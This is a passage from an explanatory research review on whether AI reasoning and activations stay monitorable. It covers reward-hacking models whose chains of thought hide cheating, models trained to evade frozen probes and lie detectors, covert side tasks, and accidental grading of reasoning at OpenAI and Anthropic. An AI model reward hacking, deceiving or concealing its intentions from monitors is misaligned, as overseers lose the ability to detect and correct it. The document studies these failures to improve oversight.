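Because the prompts were the same, a monitor couldn't detect the cheating just by checking whether the reasoning mentioned a hint. Yan and Hewitt repeated the experiment with three open models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. By the end, the copies trained with flawed rewards hacked in 87% of attempts on average, compared with 5% for those trained with correct rewards.

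The monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, saw the task and the chain of thought and had to decide whether the model was pursuing the task or something else. It flagged only 18% of the hacks, and its adjusted g-mean² averaged 0.13. Yan and Hewitt also scored how well the monitor could tell which reward a model had trained on, whether or not the model hacked in a given attempt. That score averaged 0.17. Both scores were almost zero on the judging task.

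The reasoning mostly stayed on the task in the prompt. On the length task, models wrote about keeping within the limit and then produced answers up to three times that limit. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A stronger monitor helped only where the reasoning contained something useful, such as a draft of the faulty solution. On the judging task, GPT-5.6 Luna did barely better than the much weaker GPT-4.1 mini.

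This is a plain example of incidental loss of visibility, probably because the model could satisfy the reward without thinking about it. Training updates can make long answers more likely without the model ever writing "long answers score well", and the prompt gave it no reason to write that. Monitorability also stayed low on average when Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, so the effect didn't require the prompt to contradict the reward.

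However, the reasoning did contain something that led to the hacks. Yan and Hewitt gave reasoning from the hacking models to the original, untrained models, which then wrote the answers. On the length task, those answers broke the limit 85% to 93% of the time, although they had set the limit high enough that untrained models would rarely exceed it. The reasoning listed enough topics to produce a long answer, but it usually didn't look like a plan to break a rule. A chain of thought can therefore strongly influence an answer without revealing to a monitor what is wrong with it.

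### Teaching a model to state its reward

Yan and Hewitt then tried to make the reasoning more revealing without telling the model or the monitor what the flaw was. They call their method reward description training:

1. Train a model with the flawed reward, and save its answers and rewards at regular intervals.
2. Show another language model the questions whose answers varied most in reward, and ask it for eight descriptions of what the reward favours.
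3. Put each description in the original model's prompt, and keep the one that raises its reward the most.
4. Start the training again from the original model, with the description in the prompt for half of its attempts. Compute the updates as though the description had not been there.

The model thus learns to bring up the description on its own. Half of the attempts use prompts without the description because, in early experiments where every prompt contained it, nearly all the reasoning mentioned it. Good and bad attempts mentioned it equally often, so the reward couldn't reinforce mentioning it.

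After this training, the monitor flagged 85% of the hacks, up from 18%. The adjusted g-mean² rose from 0.13 to 0.37, and the score for recognizing the reward rose from 0.17 to 0.59. The adjusted score rose less partly because it counts failed attempts to hack as non-hacks. On the coding task, a model might plan to write a buggy solution and produce one that fails every test. The flawed reward for that solution is zero, so a monitor that correctly flags the plan is marked as raising a false alarm.

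Some of the other false alarms were real mistakes by the monitor. On the judging task, the correct reward favoured equal scores, and one of the descriptions was an instruction to score the responses as a tie regardless of their quality. Models trained with the correct reward repeated such descriptions, and the monitor often flagged this as cheating.

It is also unclear how much the new reasoning reflects what drives the answers. On coding, it raised the untrained models' hack rate by 28 percentage points more than the old reasoning did, so it probably had some influence. On the length task it made almost no difference, so the model may have learned to state an objective that its answers would have followed anyway. The stated objective is still useful to a monitor, but only for flaws that it describes.

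The descriptions may be more useful than the retraining. One read, "The reward function favors the response authored by Gemini, regardless of response quality." A developer who reads that can fix the reward and doesn't need a model that admits to following it.

### Ordinary reinforcement learning at OpenAI

These results suggest that reinforcement learning should steadily make models harder to monitor, since few large training runs have perfect rewards. Guan and colleagues looked for this effect in two of OpenAI's largest runs at the time, which trained o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Neither run put direct pressure on the style or content of the model's reasoning.

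The 13 evaluations covered 24 environments. Some changed the prompt and tested whether the monitor could tell that the change had influenced the answer. Others used maths and physics problems with only a few known solution paths and checked whether the reasoning revealed one of them. In a third group, the outcome itself exposed misbehaviour. For example, a model that passes the tests for an impossible coding task must have cheated.

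In both runs, average monitorability rose early on and then stayed roughly level, apart from a notable dip midway through the Codex Max run. Monitorability largely followed the length of the reasoning. For o3, scores fell on three of the simpler evaluations. On two of them, the model had begun to reason less. On the third, which tested deliberate underperformance, the behaviour had become so rare that the measurement was mostly noise. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later introduced a way to filter out such noisy cases.

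Guan and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at that scale. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) adds that this conclusion rests on only two runs and that much larger runs might have a different effect.

Guan and colleagues deliberately reduced monitorability in models about the size of o4-mini to check that their evaluations could detect a decline. One run rewarded reasoning that made the model's later actions hard to predict. Monitorability dropped sharply, mainly because the reasoning became very short. Eventually, some of it was just a single filler word such as "Weasel". Another run penalized the model for mentioning three specific topics, including reward hacking, which reduced monitorability only slightly and in only one of the 13 evaluations. Guan and colleagues suspect the effect was small because those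 topics seldom came up during training.

### What could reconcile the results

The studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different behaviour. Yan and Hewitt looked for exactly the hacks that their flawed rewards had taught. OpenAI's evaluations covered a wide range of behaviour, most of which the training runs probably didn't teach. A new hack that never shows up in the reasoning could be common on certain training tasks and hardly affect the average across these evaluations. If the score on one of 13 evaluations fell from 0.8 to 0.2 and the others stayed the same, the average would fall by less than 0.05.

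The rewards also differed. In Yan and Hewitt's experiments, every task in a run had the same flaw, and the only way to earn full reward was to violate the prompt. A frontier run mixes many kinds of tasks, and presumably most of them reward roughly what the prompt asks for. On those tasks, reasoning about the prompt helps the model earn reward and lets a monitor see what the model is doing. OpenAI's result doesn't show what happened on any badly designed tasks in those runs.

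Another difference is how much reasoning the task needs. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examined training that rewards only correct final answers. Models could solve many of the tasks without a chain of thought, so their accuracy could improve while the reasoning still had little effect on the answer. When accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points, the reasoning affected the answer more, and an outside checker could more easily recover the answer from it. Both measures tended to fall substantially when accuracy rose less. Writing too much or favouring Gemini takes very little reasoning, and the hacking models' chains of thought on the length task averaged 144 words.

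Timing probably matters as well. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that most of the gain in monitorability came in the first 300 steps of training. Between steps 300 and 800, training on maths or science alone often brought almost no further gain, and sometimes a small loss. In OpenAI's two runs, monitorability also rose early and then levelled off. A study that compares only the beginning and end of training could report an improvement even if monitorability had been falling for some time.

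None of these explanations accounts for OpenAI's agent from the previous section, whose reasoning became more explicit as it learned to cheat without a penalty. That agent had to find the tests, work out how to change them and issue the commands, and its instructions mentioned the tests. Yan and Hewitt's models did not have to discover anything, because training could shift the length or quality of their answers directly. This suggests that flawed rewards are most likely to produce invisible hacks when the hack is a gradual bias rather than a distinct action. Researchers could test this by training one model on both kinds of flaw and comparing the monitor's recall on each.

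OpenAI's reassuring result has not held for its later models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, monitorability fell at most output lengths, so shorter outputs can't be the whole explanation. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models may differ in many other ways. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI's November study links the loss of transparency to growing capabilities, architecture, training methods and efforts to save computing power.

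### Slower losses from developers' choices

Some ordinary decisions can also reduce monitorability gradually. The best-documented example is penalizing long reasoning. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) applied such a penalty to gpt-oss-120b in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. A language model rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on whether it contained all the reasoning behind the answer and whether a person could understand it. On a set of difficult science questions, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.62 after 100 training steps and to 3.48 after 200. It also fell on two other sets of questions.

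This is a modest decline, and Anwar and colleagues could partly reverse it. They rewarded reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. For an output o that follows reasoning c, the reward is

r = (1/|o|) · [ log π(o | x, c) − log( average of π(o | x, cₖ) ) ]

where |o| is the length of the output in tokens and the average covers all the chains of thought that the model wrote for the same prompt. If an output has a probability of 40% after its own reasoning but only 10% on average, the bracket is log 4. If the output is equally likely whatever the reasoning, it is zero. A separate constraint discourages the model from changing what a given chain of thought leads to, which makes it costly to invent a private code. Further training with this reward recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on the science questions and kept 80% of the savings in length.

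Training for informative reasoning has the advantage of giving the model no monitor to evade, but Yan and Hewitt's length task shows a possible weakness. In that task, the reasoning strongly affected the output, yet the monitor rarely detected a problem. The training should help most when a monitor fails because the reasoning leaves out relevant information, and less when the information is there but the monitor doesn't recognize its significance.

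Running a model at lower reasoning effort can also make it harder to monitor, even without further training. Guan and colleagues found that monitorability was generally quite low when the reasoning was short. Asking the model follow-up questions about its behaviour helped, especially at low effort, but the gain was smaller when the monitor was given only the answers and not the reasoning behind them.

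Repairing only the faulty tasks that a monitor flags, which Baker and colleagues consider a very slight pressure towards silent hacks, can lower the monitor's recall. Suppose a model exploits 100 faulty tasks, writing down its plan on 80 of them and not on the other 20. The monitor detects 95% of the openly planned hacks and 5% of the silent ones, and the developer repairs every task it flags. About 4 tasks with open hacks and 19 with silent ones remain. The monitor's recall drops from 77% on the original hacks to about 21% on the remaining ones, although there is much less cheating overall and slightly less silent cheating. So a fall in recall doesn't always mean that the model has become more dangerous.

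If training continues, the surviving hacks are mostly ones that the monitor misses, so this is a weak form of selected evasion, even though the developer never penalizes the model for being flagged. The effect would matter more if developers repeated the process over many runs with the same monitor.

Similar filtering can happen when developers train a new model on an old model's transcripts. If they discard the transcripts that a monitor flags, most of the cheating that remains will be cheating the transcripts don't mention, and the new model may learn to cheat that way without being rewarded for it. Even without a filter, the new model can copy the old one's habit of leaving things out. Guan and colleagues also worry about deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules, because one of its steps selects reasoning based on its content.

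Little direct evidence exists on how such losses build up over generations of models, but one experiment shows that harmless-looking training text can be enough to reduce monitorability. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) took gpt-oss-20b's correct reasoning on 15,000 maths problems and had GPT-5.5 rewrite it in the voices of various characters. They then trained gpt-oss-20b to imitate the rewritten reasoning, which contained no examples of evading a monitor and no misaligned characters.

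The test tasks came with a covert side task, such as a physics question to solve alongside a science question. When the model completed the side task, its reasoning mentioned the side task less often than before, even though nobody had asked the model to hide it. The average g-mean² fell from 0.94 to 0.68, and to 0.22 when the instructions did ask the model to hide the side task. The difference remained between chains of thought of similar length.

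Monitorability fell less on side tasks that required written reasoning. On physics questions, g-mean² was 0.07 lower than the original model's when the model needed written reasoning to solve them, and 0.16 lower when it didn't. Asking the model to reason openly about any hidden task restored much of the lost monitorability, and in one test raised it above the original level. Yong and colleagues do not know why practice at writing in character made the model harder to monitor.

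## Inspecting activations instead of written reasoning

If a coding agent tampers with a test, whatever led it to do so passed through its activations, even if the agent left it out of its written reasoning. So activations may still be informative when the written reasoning no longer is. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* provides some direct evidence of this, since probes still caught most of the cheating that had disappeared from the reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says Anthropic's work on activations has become more urgent partly because text-based monitoring is expected to decline. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

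But information in the activations is useful only if a monitor can detect it, and most monitors examine only a small part of the activations. Training might move the representation of a property out of that part, much as it can remove a plan from the written reasoning.

### How a linear probe works

For each token, a layer of a language model produces a list of numbers x, 4,096 of them in the case of Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and adds an offset b:

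s = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The probe flags the text if the score s is above a threshold. The simplest way to score a whole text is to average its tokens' scores. To find the weights w and bias b, researchers record activations for texts they have already labelled, such as honest and deceptive answers, and choose the values that best separate the two groups.

Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that the probe's score changes only when the activations move along w. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a model could therefore represent something in any of the 4,095 independent directions perpendicular to w without affecting the score.

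Different weights would pick up some of those representations, but no choice of weights works for all of them. Suppose a network marks an answer as deceptive by making exactly one of two numbers high, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) mean deceptive while (0, 0) and (1, 1) mean honest. A linear probe with a threshold of zero needs w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0 to flag both deceptive cases, so w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. It needs b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 to pass both honest cases, so w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. No linear probe can meet both requirements. A small neural network could separate the cases, but it would need more examples and be harder to interpret. Linear probes work as well as they do because models seem to represent many properties as single directions, but the property a developer cares about may not be represented this way.

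### Failures without any pressure to evade

A probe may perform badly simply because its training examples differ from the inputs it is used on. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on short prompts to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged over tokens missed 14% of these requests in short prompts, and 99% when the researchers placed the request before, after or among very large amounts of code.

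Averaging explains most of this. If the 100 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and all other tokens score −1, a prompt of 150 tokens averages 3, but a prompt of 100,000 tokens averages about −0.99. The evidence is still in the activations, and a probe that took the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens missed only 3% of the long attacks. But when a probe takes a maximum, a longer text gives it more chances to raise a false alarm. One such design caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

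The labelled examples can also teach a probe the wrong property. Tsatsos trained probes to tell unsafe requests from safe ones, including safe requests with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. On a second set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the requests that sounded harmful but weren't, so they were partly detecting how harmful a request sounded.

Later training can also change how the model represents a property, so that the probe's weights no longer fit. This is called representation drift. Tsatsos measured it by training probes on four base models and applying them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes worked about as well as before. Their AUC, which is the probability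 that an unsafe prompt scores higher than a safe one, changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the original set of prompts.

Part of the reason is geometric. If two groups of activations are a distance D apart and the line between them rotates by an angle θ, the separation measured with the old weights is D · cos θ, which is 87% of the original at 30°. The probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation in the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, somewhat more than this predicts.

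This is good evidence that drift needn't break a probe, with some limits. AUC depends only on how the scores rank, so if every score rose by the same amount, AUC would stay the same while a fixed threshold flagged many more prompts. The probes also judged users' requests, not the model's intentions. The models trained by reinforcement learning alone had barely changed from their base models, so Tsatsos could not use them to test whether a probe survives change. Taylor, introducing AISI's May 2026 report on loss of oversight, lists drift during reinforcement learning among the things researchers should measure.

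### Gradients and rewards

None of that training penalized the model for what the probes detected. If a developer adds such a penalty, the result depends heavily on how they incorporate it into training.

Suppose the reward R includes a penalty proportional to the probe's score. Changing the model's weights then affects the average reward in two ways, because it changes which outputs the model writes and also which activations it computes for a given output:

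∇E[R] = E[ (R − R̄) · ∇ log π(y | x) ] + E[ ∇R ]

E is an average over the model's outputs, and R̄ is the average reward. The first term is the ordinary reinforcement learning update. The second describes how the reward for the same output would change if the weights changed.

If the probe's score enters only as a reward, training uses only the first term. The update then depends on the scores of different attempts, such as 0.3 and 2.1, but contains no information about how the activations produced them. If the gradient passes through the probe, training also uses the second term. The gradient of the score with respect to the activations is w, so the update contains the probe's weights, which give the direction and relative size of the change for each of several thousand numbers. The smallest change that lowers the score by 1 moves the activations a distance of 1/|w| directly against w, and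 this can leave the rest of the model's computation intact, including the misbehaviour.

Training with a reward alone gives a model a less direct way to escape detection. At any given point in training, the text and the model's weights together determine the activations, so two attempts at the same prompt can get different scores only if their text differs. The reward can favour wording that happens to score low, but it gives no direct signal to represent the same text differently. Hidden cheating may also be too rare for a reward to reinforce. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes an experiment in which the cheating that emerged was often lazy and obvious, and almost never hidden.

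How much protection this gives is an open question. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda is less worried about using probes only as a reward, but does not know how much harder this makes them to break. A commenter there guessed that a model would still learn fairly quickly to avoid triggering the probe, and expected that what it learned would work against more probes, whereas training with gradients through one probe would most likely defeat only that one. A more reassuring point in the discussion is that many reward models, which developers have long used to score outputs, are basically linear probes on the last layer, and nothing very bad seems to have happened to interpretability as a result. Some developers already use probes as rewards on purpose. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes using probe scores to reward a model for correcting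 or retracting hallucinated claims.

### Frozen probes and refitted probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability (2026)* tested the version in which the gradient does pass through the probe. Researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen had models answer prompts, scored the activations for harmfulness or dishonesty, and trained the models to lower the scores. A KL penalty limited other changes to the models.

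When the probe stayed fixed, the models soon evaded it. Their activations moved to the harmless side of the probe's boundary, but the models kept giving harmful answers. This evasion is selected by training, and the models don't need to represent the probe, because the training updates themselves push the activations across the boundary.

When the researchers refitted the probe after every update, the models became less harmful and more honest, with little loss of general ability. This is plausibly because each refit blocked the latest way of evading the probe, until changing the answers was easier than finding another. Some of the new answers were odd. For example, a model that had lost its ability to refuse responded to a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas.

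Nanda had been more concerned about refitted probes than frozen ones, because constant refitting might produce models that no probe could read. That did not happen here. Probes trained from scratch on the finished models separated the two classes about as well as probes trained on the original models. But the models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters. Training a new probe also requires labelled examples, and a good result on those examples would not reveal misbehaviour that had survived in a form missing from them.

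### Training on a lie detector's labels

In Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector study, the probe affected the model less directly. Each example in their dataset contains background information, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The detector was a linear probe that read the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of an answer. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. A separate reward model learned from these labels and then scored the new answers the model wrote during training.

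The trained model's answers were deceptive 8% of the time with a detector that caught 95% of lies, and 93% of the time with one that caught 57%. The rate changed abruptly at the point where the detector caught roughly 70% to 75% of lies.

Near that point, the outcome could depend on the strength of the KL penalty. At a recall of about 68%, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while with a weak one about 90% of answers were lies that the detector missed. With the weakest penalty, every answer followed nearly the same template. At a recall of 91%, the strength of the penalty mattered much less. Cundy and Gleave attribute this to so few lies escaping the detector that the reward model never learned to favour them.

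If that is right, the honesty depended partly on what the reward model had failed to learn, and a better reward model might have learned it. In a further experiment, a more powerful reward model generally led to more deception at the same recall. Larger models may therefore be riskier to train this way because they learn from fewer examples, although detectors are also more accurate for larger models.

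A model trained on a fixed set of answers, with a detector that caught 82% of lies, gave deceptive answers 15% of the time. Cundy and Gleave recommend this kind of training with a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, a strong KL penalty towards an honest model, and a separate monitor that is not used for labelling.

The study can establish only a limited amount about activations because the detector always read those of the original model, not those of the model in training. The trained model could therefore evade the detector only by writing lies that the original model represented much as it represented the truth, not by changing its own representations. Even then, the evasion was incomplete. Many of the lies scored well above truthful answers but below the threshold, so a lower threshold would have caught them but produced more false alarms.

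### Where the argument rests on analogy

Experiments on activations provide direct evidence that probes can fail on unfamiliar inputs, that a gradient through a frozen probe can teach a model to evade it, and that labels from a weak detector can teach a model to write lies the detector misses. This evidence does not directly establish that large-scale reinforcement learning, with a probe's score only in the reward, would teach a frontier model to represent its intentions where probes can't find them. People often argue for that claim in general terms. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's version from 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

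The analogy with written reasoning only partly supports this argument. Written reasoning is an output, so a reward can act directly on each word. A model can also drop a sentence it doesn't need and still tamper, but it can't tamper without the internal state that leads to tampering. On the other hand, a person can read a chain of thought without knowing what to look for, whereas a probe detects only what it was trained to detect.

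There is even less evidence about deliberate evasion. A good score on CoT-Control doesn't show that a model could steer its activations away from a probe it knows about. Shorter written reasoning also reveals less to a monitor, and this problem has no obvious counterpart in activations, although representation drift comes closest.

### Probes and translated activations in late 2026

Google DeepMind already uses probes in Gemini to detect misuse, mainly because they take little compute. A probe can check every prompt and pass only the uncertain ones to a language model. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, this combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone, even though the language model checked less than a tenth of the prompts. Anthropic has developed a similar system for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As *AI Safety at the Frontier* points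 out, both systems look for misuse by people, so their results don't address evasion that a model learns in training.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal monitoring system that uses probes to look for misconduct by the company's own models. According to *Rogue AI agents*, the probes check the activations at every token the model writes.

Newer tools are designed so that researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description, with higher rewards for closer reconstructions. Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model apparently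 believed that it was being tested but didn't say so. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that descriptions of the activations indicated this belief more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, while in most the model stated it close to 0% of the time.

The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so a description might sound plausible but be wrong, or omit a detail that hardly affects the reconstruction but matters greatly for safety. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods. According to Lindsey, by December 2026 Anthropic was running monitors in production that relied on translating internal activity into text, but its interpretability team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

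## Accidental grading of reasoning in released models

Keeping a monitor out of the reward protects a model's reasoning only if nothing else in the reward depends on that reasoning. Large training runs mix many kinds of tasks, each with its own scoring code. Some use a grader, a language model that reads an attempt and scores it. If the software by mistake passes the grader the whole transcript instead of only the result, the reasoning can affect the reward. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that they had made this mistake while training models they later released.

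### The errors and how they came to light

OpenAI published its account on 7 May 2026. According to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a news post, the error affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the mini models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4, but not GPT-5.5. The error violated OpenAI's policy. OpenAI said it had fixed the faulty reward code, and it asked Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, outside organisations that study AI risk, to check its analysis.

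Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI built a system to automatically detect training on the chain of thought, and found the problem when it ran this system on past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of attempts (which OpenAI calls trajectories and Anthropic calls episodes).

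A month earlier, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, had reported a similar technical error that gave reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, or a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

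It was not the first such case at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a separate, much smaller error, mostly near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed during training, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to avoid this. By December 2025, avoiding it was an explicit aim. In a note added to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2025) said it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought.

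The error behind the 8% also affected Claude Opus 4.7, according to a commenter on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reported that training had again accidentally supervised the reasoning, at a far lower rate.

| Model | Share of attempts scored with the reasoning visible |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 8% |
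| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | about 8%, according to Redwood Research |
| Claude Opus 4.6, separate error | less than 0.01% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 0.1% |

Redwood Research speculates that many groups at Anthropic were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It estimates that a person who looked at the exact input to the reward code in 100 random episodes would probably have found the larger error. The arithmetic supports this estimate, since a sample of 100 misses a fault present in 8% of episodes only about once in 4,000 tries. The sample misses a fault 22% of the time if it affects 1.5% of episodes, about 90% of the time at 0.1%, and about 99% of the time at 0.01%. Spot checks therefore work badly for rare errors, which may still do harm if they occur at a late and influential stage of training.

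### When exposure becomes pressure

A grader that can see a model's reasoning puts training pressure on that reasoning only if the score depends on what it contains. One commenter on Redwood's post argued that Anthropic's scores did not, because code could verify the tasks, for example by checking whether a spreadsheet ended up with the right values. Such a check gives the same reward whatever reasoning the model wrote. Another commenter replied that the reward might well have included a model's judgment of the whole attempt, and that such a judge would naturally mark down a stated intention to cheat.

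The second commenter seems to have been right, at least for some of the tasks. Anthropic says that in some cases the code with access to the reasoning included preference models, which are trained to score outputs roughly as people would. A person who read "I'll fake this result" would probably give a lower score. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of the 8% this covers, and Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning.

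Accidental grading of reasoning may have contributed to one of Mythos Preview's test results, but it can't explain the result on its own. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a covert side task without a monitor noticing. When the reasoning was long, earlier models succeeded about 0% of the time and Mythos Preview about 3.8%. One of those earlier models, Opus 4.6, had the same error in its training. Opus 4.7 also had it, at almost the same rate as Mythos Preview, but succeeded much less often. A simpler explanation for the rise is that Mythos Preview is a much more capable model.

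The share of exposed episodes fell from 7.8% in Opus 4.7 to 0.1% in Opus 4.8, which makes the change between them a kind of natural experiment. The commenter who pointed this out found no significant effect on stealth rates or on results from the monitorability tests that Anthropic took from Guan and colleagues. This is mildly reassuring, but the two models differ in other ways, and Opus 4.8 may have learned some of its reasoning habits from models that had the error. Mythos Preview's early training, for example, included transcripts from earlier models.

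### OpenAI's case that little harm was done

OpenAI had more evidence than a comparison between successive releases. It looked for damage in the grader's scores and in the finished models, and ran separate experiments to find out how much pressure it takes to change a model's reasoning.

OpenAI tested the grader by comparing its scores with and without access to the reasoning. These scores agreed about as often as those from two versions of the grader that both lacked access but had slightly different instructions. Access to the reasoning therefore changed the scores about as much as a small rewording of the prompt.

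OpenAI then checked its monitorability score, which stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. It also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant for comparison and found the score unaffected. The comparison is probably the best evidence in the investigation, but it covers only one model. OpenAI did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking, where a monitor presumably relies more on the written reasoning.

In the separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately put pressure on the chain of thought and measured whether properties of the reasoning changed, such as how confident it sounded. Various amounts of training did not change them. All but one of the experiments involved more affected samples than any released model did. If more affected samples don't make reasoning sound more confident, fewer probably didn't do so in GPT-5.4 Thinking.

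Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. It says the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying these models. Its remaining concern is about a kind of damage that none of these measurements would detect.

### The rare disclosure

Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking originally mentioned in its reasoning that it wanted power for itself, but only in 0.1% of the attempts that the faulty grader scored. The grader marks those attempts down and otherwise ignores the reasoning. During training, the model stops mentioning the goal, and the rest of its reasoning changes little.

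The share of all attempts in which this grading matters is

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

or 1.5 in 100,000. Redwood's review prints the product as 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high. That figure would be correct if the model mentioned the goal in 1% of the affected attempts, a case that Redwood considers in a footnote.

OpenAI's comparison of graders could easily miss an effect this small. Redwood thinks two graders with slightly different instructions might plausibly disagree on 3% of attempts. If access to the reasoning raised the disagreement from 3% to 3.1%, each comparison would need well over 200,000 attempts for the difference to reach two standard errors. Even a sample that large would not be conclusive, because the 3% depends on how different the two sets of instructions are, and nobody can say exactly how different they should be.

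The monitorability score would hardly change either. It mostly measures whether a monitor can detect behaviour that the evaluations are designed to bring out, and a spontaneous remark about wanting power might not appear in any of them. Even if it did, and losing it lowered a monitor's recall by 0.1 percentage points, from 90% to 89.9%, the drop would be hard to distinguish from chance variation. With 1,000 cases of misbehaviour in the test, chance alone moves the measured recall by about one percentage point in either direction.

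OpenAI's deliberate experiments come closest to answering the objection, because they test how much pressure it takes to change reasoning at all. But different properties of the reasoning may change at different speeds. A confident tone appears throughout a chain of thought, and a model may have many reasons to keep it or drop it. A rare remark that doesn't help with the task might disappear much more easily. Redwood would like OpenAI to repeat the experiments with properties like this.

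Redwood also considers a weaker but broader effect, in which the grader mostly ignores the reasoning but shifts its score by one point out of ten in 1% of cases. This would be harder to spot in the grader's behaviour. But Redwood expects that if it damaged monitorability dangerously, the damage would probably show up in the monitorability score. The narrow effect is a bigger problem for OpenAI's evidence because it could be complete where it occurs without changing the average.

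### Why a tiny share can be a lot of training

Whether 1.5 attempts in 100,000 could teach a model anything depends on the total number of attempts. OpenAI treats the scale of its reinforcement learning as commercially sensitive. Redwood guesses that the training run might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case those attempts would account for 150 million tokens. By comparison, an entire coding run by Wong and colleagues would total about 100 million tokens at 1,000 tokens per output, and in many of those runs the model learned to cheat despite a penalty.

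Redwood also makes the stronger claim that even a run scaled down by its printed figure might contain more reinforcement learning, on a more capable model, than almost any of the research on how quickly such training damages monitorability. The corrected figure makes the scaled-down run ten times smaller, so this claim is less certain. By Redwood's guess, the run would still be about the size of a complete academic experiment.

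In the toy model of selection, grading the reasoning in only a small share of attempts slows the loss of disclosures, but a long enough training run still produces the same loss. A penalty in this model reduces a behaviour by the same proportion in each unit of training, however rare the behaviour is. If a grader sees the reasoning in every attempt and takes off 1 point for a disclosure, disclosures fall to a hundredth of their original share after ln(100), or about 4.6, units of training. If it sees the reasoning in only 1.5% of attempts, and the model behaves the same way whether or not the grader can see, this takes about 307 units.

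Real training is messier because a behaviour this rare produces few examples, other rewards may push the opposite way, and the model might learn to leave out the remark only on the kinds of task where it was penalised. Redwood assumes the effect of weak pressure is proportional to its total amount, so a large run with a little pressure changes the reasoning about as much as a small run consisting only of that pressure. It knows of no strong evidence against this but says the teams who do such training at AI companies probably know much more.

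Ten trillion tokens may also be too high a guess for the affected part of training. If attempts averaged, say, 10,000 tokens, a run of that size would contain a billion attempts, and the faulty grader would have scored 1.5% of them, or 15 million. OpenAI says that nearly all of its deliberate experiments had more affected samples than this model did. Few such experiments use 15 million samples, so either OpenAI's were enormous or the grader scored far fewer attempts than the guess implies. Redwood notes that OpenAI doesn't make clear how much of the reinforcement learning the 1.5% refers to.

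### What an audit would have to look for

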